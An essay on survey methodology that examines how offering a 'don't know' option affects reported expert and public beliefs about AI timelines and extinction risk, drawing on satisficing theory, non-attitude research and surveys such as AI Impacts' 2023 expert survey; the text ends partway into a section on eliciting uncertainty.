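# How a "Don't Know" Option Changes What Surveys Report About Expert Beliefs on AI

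## What a don't-know option is and why it matters for AI surveys

A don't-know option is a survey answer such as "don't know", "not sure" or "no opinion", listed beside the substantive answers. Survey researchers have disagreed for decades about whether to include one. The choice matters for AI because many of the figures in circulation on when very powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it may be come from surveys of researchers, officials and the public. Those figures depend partly on which answers are available to people who have no view.

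### One question, four formats

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question was part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the group has run repeatedly since 2016 among people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people took part in the 2023 round and that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Most of the others received one of two variants, one about human inability to control advanced AI systems and one that added a limit of 100 years.

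Suppose one of these researchers works on image compression and has never formed a view about extinction. If the form has a don't-know option, the researcher ticks it, and the survey team can count how many people did.

Skipping means leaving a question blank in a survey that allows blanks but shows no don't-know option. A blank is harder to interpret than a "don't know" answer, because people skip questions when they are bored, irritated or rushed, as well as when they don't know the answer.

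A filter question is a separate question, placed before the main one, about whether the respondent has an opinion on the topic. It might read, "Have you thought enough about AI and human extinction to have an opinion?" Respondents who answer no skip the extinction question.

A forced choice is a question that lists only substantive answers, whether or not respondents may skip it. The ESPAI extinction question is a forced choice because a researcher with no view can only give a percentage or leave it blank. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the main questions and the answers to them, and none of the questions includes a don't-know option. Typing "no idea" into a number box would have been no better than skipping the question, because Grace and colleagues removed non-numerical answers to numerical questions unless they could read one clear number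 in them.

One question in the 2023 survey could not be skipped, and everyone who saw it answered it. Respondents had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence" for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

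### Missing answers and made-up ones

Survey researchers distinguish item nonresponse, when a respondent takes the survey but gives no substantive answer to a particular question, from unit nonresponse, when an invited person does not take the survey at all. ESPAI had little item nonresponse but a lot of unit nonresponse. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, while 85% of the researchers with working email addresses never took part. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, ESPAI's lead researcher, Grace, argues from the high answer rate that skipping can have had only a tiny effect on the results. This is a good reply to the worry that unconcerned researchers skipped the extinction question, but the answer rate does not show how many of those who answered had a view before AI Impacts asked for one.

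A non-attitude is an answer from someone who had no view before being asked. If an image-compression researcher writes 5% only because the survey requires a number, that answer looks the same in the data as the 5% of a colleague who has thought about the question for years. Satisficing, by contrast, means giving the easiest acceptable answer instead of thinking the question through, and people with relevant knowledge can do it too. A tired expert on AI risk may write a round 10% to get to the next page, or tick "don't know" for the same reason if the form offers it. So a don't-know option may remove some non-attitudes from the results, but it may also let satisficers skip questions they could have answered.

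Whoever reports the results must then choose a base, the group used to calculate a percentage. If 20 of 100 people tick "don't know" and 40 give a chance of 10% or more, those 40 are 40% of everyone asked but 50% of those who gave a number.

### What a respondent may mean by "don't know"

People might tick "don't know" on the extinction question for different reasons. An image-compression researcher, for example, might mean "I have no view". AI Impacts came close to identifying such people by also asking respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest of the five answers was explained as "I can't remember thinking about this". The explanation did not reach "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" until the fourth level. People below that level still received the extinction question and could give a percentage. Grace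 reports that people on the two lowest levels gave the same median as the whole sample, and uses this to show that worried enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure. The match is less reassuring about whether respondents had views at all, because people who are guessing might also give a low round number.

A second researcher means "I have a view but am very unsure". This person may have read the arguments closely and concluded that the chance lies somewhere between 1% and 40%. A don't-know answer discards that range, and a single percentage records only one point in it.

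Other respondents choose "don't know" because they think nobody can answer the question. They may be very confident of this, and a survey that treats their answer as ignorance misrecords a firm opinion. Some may object to the wording. AI Impacts joined extinction to "severe disempowerment" in its question, and Grace lists as a weakness that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's probability falls on literal extinction. Others may object to the whole exercise, and Grace records the criticism that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a related complaint that the framing of the extinction question itself inflates the danger. It also reported critics' view that speculation about the far future draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other present harms.

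### Four types of answer

Surveys on AI mostly collect answers in one of four forms, and "don't know" does a different job in each.

On an agreement scale, respondents rate how far they agree with a statement. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In that survey, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The two shares add up to 100%, so these figures don't count anyone as undecided. Here "don't know" means that the respondent cannot say which side to take. Where a scale has a midpoint, people without a view may choose it, although a midpoint is a substantive answer. For example, someone who rates a problem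 "as hard" as others in AI has made a comparison.

A probability already expresses doubt about whether an event will happen. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably will not happen, so "don't know" must mean doubt about the number itself. Respondents can easily confuse the two kinds of doubt. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "no idea", but a researcher who enters 50% for that reason has given extinction ten times the probability that the median respondent gave it.

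Dates are more complicated because survey teams ask for them in two ways. A fixed-years question asks for the chance of an event by a given year, while a fixed-probabilities question asks for the year by which its chance reaches a given level. For high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts asked a random half of respondents how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years would pass before the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The analysts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points.

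This is a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of the same question. The two versions should give the same forecast, but the even-odds date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

Asking for three points lets unsure respondents show their uncertainty by giving a 10% date that is near and a 90% date that is centuries away. But respondents with no view have to invent three numbers instead of one. On a date question, "don't know when" can also seem similar to "never", which is a definite forecast. Grace and colleagues kept answers such as "never" and "infinity" by entering them as 100,000,000 years, but no number can represent "don't know".

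The remaining form of question asks respondents to choose among scenarios. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that 46% of those experts expect the ability to build the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Here, "don't know" might mean that the respondent finds both futures equally likely, expects something not on the list, or has never thought about the question. The Council suggests that the split reflects two incompatible theories, one in which progress keeps requiring enormous computing power and one in which breakthroughs make progress cheap. That may be right, but guesses from people with no theory would also pull the results towards an even split, and the article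 doesn't report what share of respondents had no view.

Some teams avoid all four forms. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a group at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Respondents didn't have to make up a number, but the wording presumes that they worry about something.

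### Who relies on the numbers

People who commission these surveys often have policymakers in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran one in 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili (2026) writes in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the aim was to understand more clearly how national security professionals think about timelines and the probability of losing control of AI. The 111 respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials. All were security experts who deal with AI policy, but only some were technical experts on AI.

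Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, describes the launch of a survey in which most respondents expected systems close to human-level general intelligence within a few years, and over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they would accept. A questioner at the launch asked which concrete actions policymakers should take based on the results. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute proposed detailed talks with China, a search for steps the executive branch could take without Congress, and a programme to get AI cyber-defence tools to poorly funded defenders such as water and rural power utilities.

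DiMolfetta (2026), writing for Nextgov, a news site on US government technology, also reduced the findings to a single loss-of-control estimate in the headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans…*. Non-attitudes can inflate a count of people at or above 10%, since 10% is an easy answer to give without a real opinion. Respondents' views were also changing while the survey was open. In the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili said that many had needed to revise their own predictions in recent months, but still offered the findings as a baseline for later work.

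Grace argues that such figures are worth using because policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future", and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people often beat the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. This is a strong argument, but it depends on the answers being the guesses of informed people. Grace also recommends treating the figures as rough estimates that need closer analysis, and not acting on the exact numbers.

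### Three positions on what to do

Some survey methodologists would leave out the don't-know option because people who have a view will tick it to avoid the effort of answering. Others would include it because people who have no view will otherwise give answers that look the same as real ones. Still others would ask everyone for an answer and how sure they are of it, because a don't-know answer could mean anything from mild hesitation to complete ignorance.

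Much of the dispute depends on who chooses "don't know" when a survey offers it. A split-ballot experiment, which offers the option to a random half of the sample and compares the two halves' answers, can help settle this. Researchers have run many such experiments, but most asked members of the public about politics. AI researchers are more comfortable with probabilities than the average voter and know the technology at first hand, so they may report fewer non-attitudes. But as Grace and colleagues point out, their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. On human extinction, an image-compression specialist may be closer to an ordinary voter than to a specialist in AI risk. In 2023 AI Impacts randomised the framing of its date questions, the wording of its extinction question and an example in its question on safety research, but not the presence of a don't-know option.

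## The case for leaving the option out

Survey methodologists who leave out the don't-know option accept that some people have no opinion, but they expect the option to attract many others who could give a meaningful answer. This expectation is based on the theory of satisficing, which Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought into survey research in 1987 and Krosnick set out more fully in 1991.

### Why people cut the work short

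*Satisficing in Surveys*, a 2019 review by Roberts and three co-authors, divides answering a question into four stages. For the ESPAI extinction question, a researcher must first understand the question, which includes deciding what "severe disempowerment" covers. They then search their memory for anything relevant, such as papers, talks and arguments with colleagues, weigh what they recall, and finally convert their judgement into a percentage.

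Krosnick distinguished two degrees of satisficing. In the weak form, people go through all four stages carelessly, so they tend to pick the first acceptable answer on a list or agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. In the strong form, they skip at least one stage and may choose an answer at random, give every item on a list the same rating, or say "don't know".

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, attribute this behaviour to surveys requiring a lot of mental effort for little reward. Many people begin an interview willingly because they enjoy expressing themselves or want to help, but they satisfy those wishes early and then grow tired or impatient.

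In Krosnick's 1991 version, satisficing depends on three things: how difficult the question is, how able the respondent is and how motivated the respondent is. Roberts gives the relation as

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. The ratio can exceed 1, so it is better read as a rough index than as a true probability. Because ability and motivation multiply each other, halving a respondent's motivation doubles the index however able that person is. A brilliant researcher who is bored may therefore satisfice as much as a less able respondent who is trying hard.

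A visible "don't know" option gives respondents an especially easy way to avoid the work of answering. They can choose it before searching their memory, and its presence on the form suggests that the survey team will accept it. According to this theory, some of the respondents who choose it would think the question through and report a view if the option were left out.

### Nine experiments in household surveys

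Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*. They used nine experiments from three household surveys, conducted face to face or by telephone around 1990. The experiments compared questions with and without a no-opinion option.

People with less education chose the option more often, as did people who put little effort into the interview. People also chose it more often when they answered in secret instead of aloud, and on questions later in the questionnaire.

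The education result is weak evidence for satisficing, because less educated people may simply know less about the topics. The effects of secrecy and question order are stronger evidence, because respondents lose patience during an interview but not knowledge, and those answering in secret have nobody to impress with a thoughtful reply.

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues then checked whether offering the option improved the answers that remained. They first tested consistency over time. If 80 of 100 people have firm views on a yes-or-no question and the other 20 guess at random, about 90 will give the same answer when asked twice. If a don't-know option removes the 20 guessers, all 80 who are left should be consistent. The second test changed the question in a way that should shift the answers of people with real opinions. Guessers would not react to the change, so removing them should make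 the average reaction stronger.

The answers were no worse on either measure without the no-opinion option. The experimenters concluded that including the option may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions. Many survey organisations have since followed their advice to leave it out.

These tests can miss respondents who have no view. If only 5 people in 100 are guessing, removing them raises consistency from 97.5% to 100%, a gap that an experiment can easily fail to detect. A respondent with no view can also be perfectly consistent, for example by choosing the middle of the scale every time.

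Removing the option may also push satisficers towards a different shortcut. Krosnick and Alwin note that when a question has no don't-know option, some people pick the first or last answer because of its position. They also describe an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked whether Russian leaders wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were working for real peace with Israel. Without a no-opinion option, people who trusted one side usually trusted the other too. When interviewers used a filter question to set aside people without an opinion, the two answers were unrelated.

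Krosnick and Alwin say it is hard to know which result is right, because people could be satisficing whether they say "don't know" to the filter or offer an opinion without it. The same caution applies to the 2002 experiments, which show that the option attracts people who are avoiding effort but don't show what those people do without it.

### Silence as a way of hiding a view

People may also say "don't know" when they have a clear view that they don't want to admit. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied a question from the 1992 National Election Study, a long-running American survey, on whether the federal government should ensure that black and white children go to the same schools. Reported support was 49.4%, but 35.3% of respondents gave no opinion. The interviewer had first asked them a filter question about whether they were concerned enough to favour one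 side, which gave them an early and polite way to avoid answering.

Berinsky suspected that some of the silent respondents opposed integration and feared that the interviewer would disapprove. To test this, he estimated two equations together. One predicted whether a person would give an opinion, using measures such as political knowledge and the number of calls needed to arrange the interview. The other predicted which side the person would take. Berinsky measured the correlation, ρ, between the parts of people's behaviour that the two equations left unexplained. If ρ were zero, knowing that someone had stayed silent would not help any further in predicting their side, whereas a positive ρ would mean that people who spoke up were more likely to favour integration than otherwise similar people who stayed silent.

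The estimate of ρ was positive and almost three times its standard error, and Berinsky concluded that the poll overstated support for integration. This inference depends on the model, because nobody knows what the respondents who gave no answer thought. So Berinsky applied the method to the 1989 New York mayoral election, a racially charged contest with a known result, and predicted the result more accurately than the raw figures from pre-election polls did.

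A more recent test, Martinez and Ramírez's *Silent Voices or More than a Feeling?* (2025), gave mixed results. It used a 2022 survey that asked Americans how warmly they felt towards the people who stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Six percent declined to answer, compared with an average of just under 1% across the survey's questions. If all of them were sympathisers, the share with warm feelings would rise from the reported 14% to about a fifth. However, the racial attitudes that earlier research had linked to support for the attack did not significantly predict declining in the whole sample, only among non-white respondents. Women were more likely than men to decline.

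AI researchers may feel the kind of pressure from an employer that other respondents feel from a disapproving interviewer. Suppose an engineer at a company that sells AI models privately puts the chance of human extinction at 30%, while the company tells the public that the risks are manageable. If a survey offers "don't know", the engineer can choose it without lying, and the results will be missing a high estimate. A sceptic at a company known for its warnings about AI might withhold a low estimate in the same way, so the bias could run in either direction.

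This parallel is a conjecture. Grace reports that in 2023 the median risk given by respondents was at least 5% in both industry and academia, so any pressure in industry did not push its median below that level. But such pressure could still affect who takes part, or how far above 5% the answers are.

Even if some researchers hide their views, leaving out the option may not reveal them. Martinez and Ramírez warn that people who must answer a sensitive question may give a neutral or socially acceptable reply instead of their real view. The engineer might write 5%, which is worse for the survey than a "don't know" because it looks like a sincere estimate.

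Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues found that secrecy made people choose "no opinion" more often. Respondents who are sure of their anonymity have less reason to hide their views, but with no one to impress, they also have less reason to make an effort. The second effect apparently mattered more in these surveys. On an anonymous web form, AI researchers may therefore be more likely to use "don't know" to save effort than to protect themselves.

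### Policy already depends on guesses

Grace argues that policy already relies on guesses and may as well use informed ones. This argument does not depend on satisficing. She accepts that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. She adds that even rough answers from researchers disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

Only the first of these arguments, that policymakers need the whole field's best available guess, supports leaving out the don't-know option. That guess requires answers from nearly everyone, including cautious people who would decline if they could. A survey can show that some researchers are worried with answers from the worried ones alone, and a don't-know option would not stop them from answering.

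Missing answers can leave the field's median very uncertain. Suppose 100 researchers receive the extinction question and 35 tick "don't know", about the share who gave no opinion in Berinsky's example. The median for all 100 is roughly the 15th lowest of the 65 numbers collected if those 35 would all have given very low numbers, and roughly the 50th lowest if they would all have given very high ones. If only four skip the question, close to the average skip rate in ESPAI, the median must lie between about the 46th and 50th lowest of 96 numbers. Grace makes a similar worst-case calculation for 2023 and finds that the median stays at 5%.

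But this precision is useful only if the extra numbers contain information. Grace acknowledges that researchers' forecasts differ so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, but notes that their combined judgement may still be good. Combining guesses works best when some are too high and others too low, so that the errors cancel out. The errors of people without a view may not cancel, because these people often choose the same few round numbers.

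Grace's best evidence that the answers contain real judgement is that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to, though somewhat higher than, those of respondents who had thought less. The quick answers would be much less useful to policymakers if thinking harder made people sharply revise them.

### From households to AI researchers

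Unlike AI surveys conducted through web forms, the 2002 experiments used interviewers, who can encourage a hesitant person to keep thinking. A researcher answering a web form with no don't-know option may type any number to reach the next page. Defenders of leaving the option out can reply that the secrecy result suggests "don't know" is even more tempting online. Both points are plausible, and experiments in online surveys are a better guide for weighing them than interviews from around 1990.

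The second difference is education. The option attracted the least educated respondents most, and AI researchers are among the most educated people surveyed. If they rarely use "don't know" as a shortcut, those who tick it are more likely to mean it, and leaving out the option would mostly add made-up answers.

Defenders of leaving the option out can reply that personal involvement in a topic may not protect against satisficing. Krosnick and Alwin analyzed the 1980 General Social Survey, in which interviewers asked about a third of the 1,468 American adults to rate how important 13 qualities, such as honesty and good manners, are in a child. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, which Krosnick and Alwin treated as a sign of satisficing. More educated people varied their ratings more, but parents varied theirs no more than people without children, although the subject presumably mattered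 more to parents. However, the analysis tested careless ratings, not "don't know" answers, and being a parent is a crude measure of how much someone has thought about children's qualities.

The difficulty of the questions also supports leaving the option out. Forecasting extinction is much harder than rating good manners, and in Krosnick's formula, harder questions make everyone more likely to satisfice. The question about extinction or severe disempowerment also came at the end of the 2023 ESPAI, and the household respondents were most likely to choose "no opinion" at the end of a questionnaire.

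Later research offers the theory qualified support. Roberts and her co-authors reviewed 141 studies published between 1987 and 2015, of which 38 examined "don't know" answers or no-opinion filters. In 24 of the 38, such answers were more common where the theory predicts more satisficing, and in 8 the results contradicted the theory. Support was weaker for the theory's predictions about careless ratings, which 15 studies fitted and 12 did not. But people are also more likely not to know the answer when questions are hard or their education is limited, so many of the 24 would also fit the view that people who answer "don't know" really don't know.

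The review also found weaknesses in tests of the theory. Of the 64 studies that could have checked whether difficulty, ability and motivation act in combination, only half found such an effect. When results went against the theory, researchers usually concluded that nobody was satisficing in that survey rather than that the theory was wrong. Journals may also have published fewer of the studies that found no effect.

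The evidence is thinnest on whether knowing or having thought about the subject makes a difference, which is the question that matters most for AI researchers. Only four of the 141 studies looked at this, while 36 compared people by their highest level of education.

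## The case for offering the option

Survey methodologists who favor a don't-know option worry more that respondents will make up opinions without it than that they will withhold real ones when it is offered. Their case goes back to interviews with American voters in the 1950s, many of whom changed sides on major political questions as if at random.

### Answers that changed at random

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers repeated questions about policies such as foreign aid, school desegregation and federal housing. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had answered by coin flip, about 10 in 20 would have.

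Some of these people may have changed their minds. If opinions drifted gradually, a person's 1958 answer should predict their 1960 answer better than their 1956 answer does, but Converse found that the two predicted it equally well. The only plausible explanation he could find was that some people never changed their opinion and the rest answered at random each time. If that were strictly true for the typical question and the random answers were fair coin flips, about 70 people in 100 were guessing. The other 30 would repeat their answer because they believed it, and 35 of the guessers would repeat theirs by chance. The estimate of 70 would be lower if some people had really changed their minds.

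Converse tested the model on whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. He chose this question because little had happened in those years to shift a firm opinion on it, and most people had little reason to form one. The model fitted the answers almost perfectly, and he estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had real opinions on the question. It fitted answers to other questions somewhat less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who had really changed their minds.

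In the 1956 and 1960 surveys, interviewers explained that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything. They then used a filter question to ask whether people had an opinion before asking what it was (Tom Smith quotes the questionnaires in *Nonattitudes*, his 1981 review of later research). Converse still found many apparent guessers among those who said they had an opinion. So even a good filter will miss some people who have no view.

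### Were the questions to blame?

Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that the fault lay mainly in the questions. A person with a steady opinion may read a vague question differently in 1956 and 1958, and so give different answers without changing their mind. If Achen is right, a clearer question would help more than a don't-know option, which might remove people who have real opinions. The ESPAI question could have this problem, because it combines extinction with severe disempowerment and a researcher may have either in mind.

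Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had brought up a topic themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The same wording therefore worked well for people who cared about the subject.

Later tests gave each side some support. If Converse were right, people with little education or interest in politics should have switched sides most often. Achen, Robert Erikson and Smith all worked with the same interviews, and none of them found this pattern. This counts against Converse, but general interest in politics may be a poor guide to whether someone has thought about a particular issue. When Schuman and Presser asked people how important each issue was to them, those who considered it important gave more consistent answers.

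Another test is whether a person's answers fit together, since a guess should be unrelated to their other opinions. Smith compared answers on power and housing with answers on four other domestic questions, using gamma, a measure that is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely linked as possible. Gamma averaged 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958 among people who stayed on the same side, but 0.09 and 0.13 among those who switched. On this question, at least, the switchers were close to guessing. Overall, Smith judged that hidden non-attitudes are common, but that opinions range from none through weak and changeable to firm, with no sharp line between them.

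Experts may have more stable opinions than the public. Converse estimated that 18 congressmen in 20 would take the same position after two years, but he inferred this from how closely their answers matched their votes, not from repeated interviews. Congressmen also work on these policies for a living. Converse found that most people with firm opinions on one issue had none on many others, and he called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public". Many AI researchers may likewise be outside the issue public for human extinction.

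If AI researchers were asked the same question twice, changed answers would be weaker evidence of guessing than they were in Converse's interviews about power and housing. His method needed a subject on which little happened between interviews, and a researcher who moves from 5% to 15% in two years may have learned something.

### What guessing does to a percentage

Converse's model makes it possible to work out how far guesses distort a result. Let g be the share of respondents who have no view and pick one of two answers at random, and let s be the share of the others who say yes. The published result will then be

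reported yes = (1 − g)s + g/2

Suppose 20% of respondents have no view and guess, splitting evenly between yes and no, while 70% of the others say yes. The reported yes share would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1, or 66%. If a don't-know option removed all the guessers and nobody else, the yes share would be 70% of those who gave an answer, or 56% of everyone asked.

The guesses move the result only four points, and always towards 50%, so they cannot turn a majority into a minority. The bigger error is that 66 people in 100 appear to be in favour when only 56 are, and all 100 appear to have a view when 20 have none.

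Guessing can also create differences between groups, as Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) predict in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* when setting up an online experiment. If 70% of the people with a view say yes in each of two groups, but 10% of the first group and 40% of the second are guessing at random, the results will be 68% and 62%, a six-point gap between groups whose real opinions are identical. A comparison of AI safety specialists with other AI researchers could show a gap of this kind.

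The formula assumes that guessers split evenly, but they may not. If a share b of them say yes, the last term becomes g × b. This matters for AI surveys that count how many respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. Suppose that 40% of the researchers with a view put the chance at 10% or more, and that 20% of respondents are guessing. If nine in ten guessers write a number in that range, such as 10% or 50%, the published share is 50%. If nearly all of them write 1% or 5%, it is about 32%. A reader who doesn't know which numbers people write when they have no view can't tell whether the published share is too high or too low.

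### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Researchers can observe non-attitudes directly by asking about something on which nobody can have an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues invented a law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and asked people whether Congress should repeal it. In one of their studies, a third of respondents in the Cincinnati area took a side. Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

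Far fewer people gave an opinion when the question let them decline to give one. HuffPost's *Beware* (2013) describes a Cincinnati experiment in which the share with an opinion on the Public Affairs Act fell from 24% to 4% once people could answer that they hadn't thought much about the issue. Schuman and Presser ended one version of their question with "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" Survey researchers often call such wording a filter, and van de Maat notes in *Public opinion without opinions?* (2019) that they tend to treat filter questions and don't-know options as variants of one device. Both examples here are don't-know options, because people chose them in place of a substantive answer.

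In the household surveys that Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues studied, some of the people who chose "don't know" may have had a view. But nobody had a view on the fictitious Public Affairs Act, so when the option reduced the share of people giving an opinion from 24% to 4%, it removed only invented opinions.

Schuman and Presser called people "floaters" if they give an opinion when a question has no don't-know option but choose that option when it is offered. Floaters are common on real issues too. Smith reports that adding the option typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment on the General Social Survey, the share of people who did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative rose from 4.7% to 22.4% when the option was offered. Floaters can also change how opinions relate to one another, as in Schuman and Presser's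 questions on Russian and Arab intentions. But floaters on real issues may include both people with no view and people avoiding effort, and Schuman and Presser called their own understanding of floaters "rudimentary".

Evidence is mixed on whether education discourages people from inventing opinions. Less educated people usually say "don't know" more often, but Smith, in *Educated Don't Knows*, found that they were more likely than others to give an opinion on the obscure and invented laws. The gap shrank to less than two points when the question included a don't-know option. When Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, asked the British public about two invented bills, education made no difference, so AI researchers' education may not keep them from inventing answers. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, while people who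 knew more about politics were less likely to. AI researchers have both an interest in AI, which encourages them to answer questions about its future, and knowledge of it, which should discourage baseless answers.

### Answers built on the spot

People who give an opinion on a law they know nothing about do not always answer at random. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* describes a British YouGov poll on an invented law in which the answers did look random, with 9% for repeal and 9% against. But many of Schuman and Presser's respondents seem to have based their answers on the name of the bill. They favoured controlling inflation, assumed that the Monetary Control Act, which was actually about bank regulation, would do that, and so supported it.

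Telling respondents who supports a proposal can strongly affect their answers, even when they can choose "unsure." In 2013, HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question about the fictitious Public Affairs Act online, with "unsure" among the answers, and 15% gave an opinion. Other respondents were told that President Obama wanted to repeal the Act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. When the question instead attributed the proposal to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

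In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a more general explanation, which van de Maat contrasts with Converse's. In their account, most people have a mix of often conflicting considerations rather than a ready-made opinion, and they answer from whichever are uppermost in their minds at the time. News coverage, recent experiences, and the wording and order of the questions all affect which considerations come to mind. People's answers therefore vary between interviews, even though each answer reflects something they really think.

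This weakens the case for the option, because a person with half-formed thoughts may tick "don't know", and the survey then loses some useful information. It also makes the effect of leaving the option out harder to predict. Elkjær and Wlezien point out that answers built this way can push reported support up or down, while answers chosen by coin flip pull it towards 50%. Zaller later wrote that the core of the model "remains sound", but that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions the model explains best, those that political leaders shape. He listed Converse's issue publics among the things the book had left out.

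If Zaller and Feldman's account applies to AI researchers, the same person may answer 10% on the extinction question just after reading a warning from a famous colleague and 2% after spending a morning correcting a chatbot's mistakes. Both answers reflect real considerations, but neither is a settled expert judgement, and policymakers can't tell that from a survey without a don't-know option.

### The midpoint as a hidden "don't know"

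A middle answer such as "neither agree nor disagree" gives people another way to avoid admitting they have no view. When Sturgis and Smith asked about two invented bills, 15% of respondents took a side on one and 11% on the other, while between a fifth and a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose".

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle alternatives revisited*, investigated what people mean when they choose a neutral answer. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 British adults one of three questions, chosen at random. The questions were about satisfaction with the European Commission, the importance of nanotechnology to Britain, and whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweigh its dangers. Each had five answers, with a neutral one in the middle. The cards that listed the answers did not include "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if people said it.

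Interviewers then asked everyone who had chosen the middle answer whether they had an opinion "right in the middle" or didn't really have one. People who rejected both descriptions explained their answer in their own words, and coders classified the explanations. Of those who chose the middle, 79% had no opinion on the European Commission, 84% had none on nanotechnology and 69% had none on genetically modified food. In the original answers, 29% of respondents appeared to have no view on the Commission. Adding those who had chosen the middle without having an opinion raised this to 52%.

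Moving these people out of the middle also changed the comparison between men and women. Men appeared significantly more satisfied with the Commission before the correction, but afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Satisficing does not explain the results well. Among people who hid their lack of opinion on the Commission, 46% said they were fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who openly said "don't know". Sturgis, Roberts and Smith concluded that interested people feel they ought to have an opinion and use the middle answer to save face. AI researchers could feel the same about AI, although the evidence comes from surveys of the general public on subjects chosen because few people had thought about them.

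In a second experiment that year, half of the respondents saw "don't know" on the card. The option did not reduce use of the middle answer on either question the team repeated. On the question about the Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but the increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied. They may have been guessers who now admitted they didn't know or satisficers who had found an easier answer, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The clearer lesson for surveys that use agreement scales is that a follow-up question, unlike a don't-know option, separates people with no opinion from those with a middle view.

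### What "don't know" answers contain

The case for offering the option also depends on most people who choose it lacking a view. Elkjær and Wlezien summarise several recent studies that suggest they do. Luskin and Bullock (2011) found that "don't know" answers to factual questions reflect missing knowledge more than an attempt to hide something. Purdam and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for both factual and attitude questions across several countries. Graham (2021) found that "don't know" answers are closely related to other people's confidence in the answers they do give.

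However, many people who give no substantive answer are torn between the alternatives. In the 1956 election interviews, people could say that they had no opinion or choose "not sure, it depends". Smith calculated that, across 15 questions, about 61% of the answers that took no side meant no opinion and 34% meant the person was undecided. In 1960, the shares across eight questions were 53% and 41%. On power and housing in 1958, the undecided were more interested in politics than people with no opinion, and more of them had been to college (23% compared with 4%).

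AI researchers are far more educated than voters in the 1950s were, so undecided researchers may make up a larger share of those who tick "don't know" on a question about extinction.

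## The case for measuring how unsure people are

Survey results don't distinguish undecided researchers from those who have no view, whether or not the survey offers a don't-know option. Some economists and risk analysts would therefore ask everyone to give an answer and say how sure they are of it. They disagree about how to ask, partly because of an older dispute over whether one number can express ignorance.

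### One price or two

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, argued in the 1930s that a person can put a probability on any event, however little they know about it. He treated a probability as a betting price. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if high-level machine intelligence arrives by 2040, and nothing otherwise. Someone equally willing to buy or sell it at $30 puts the probability at 30%.

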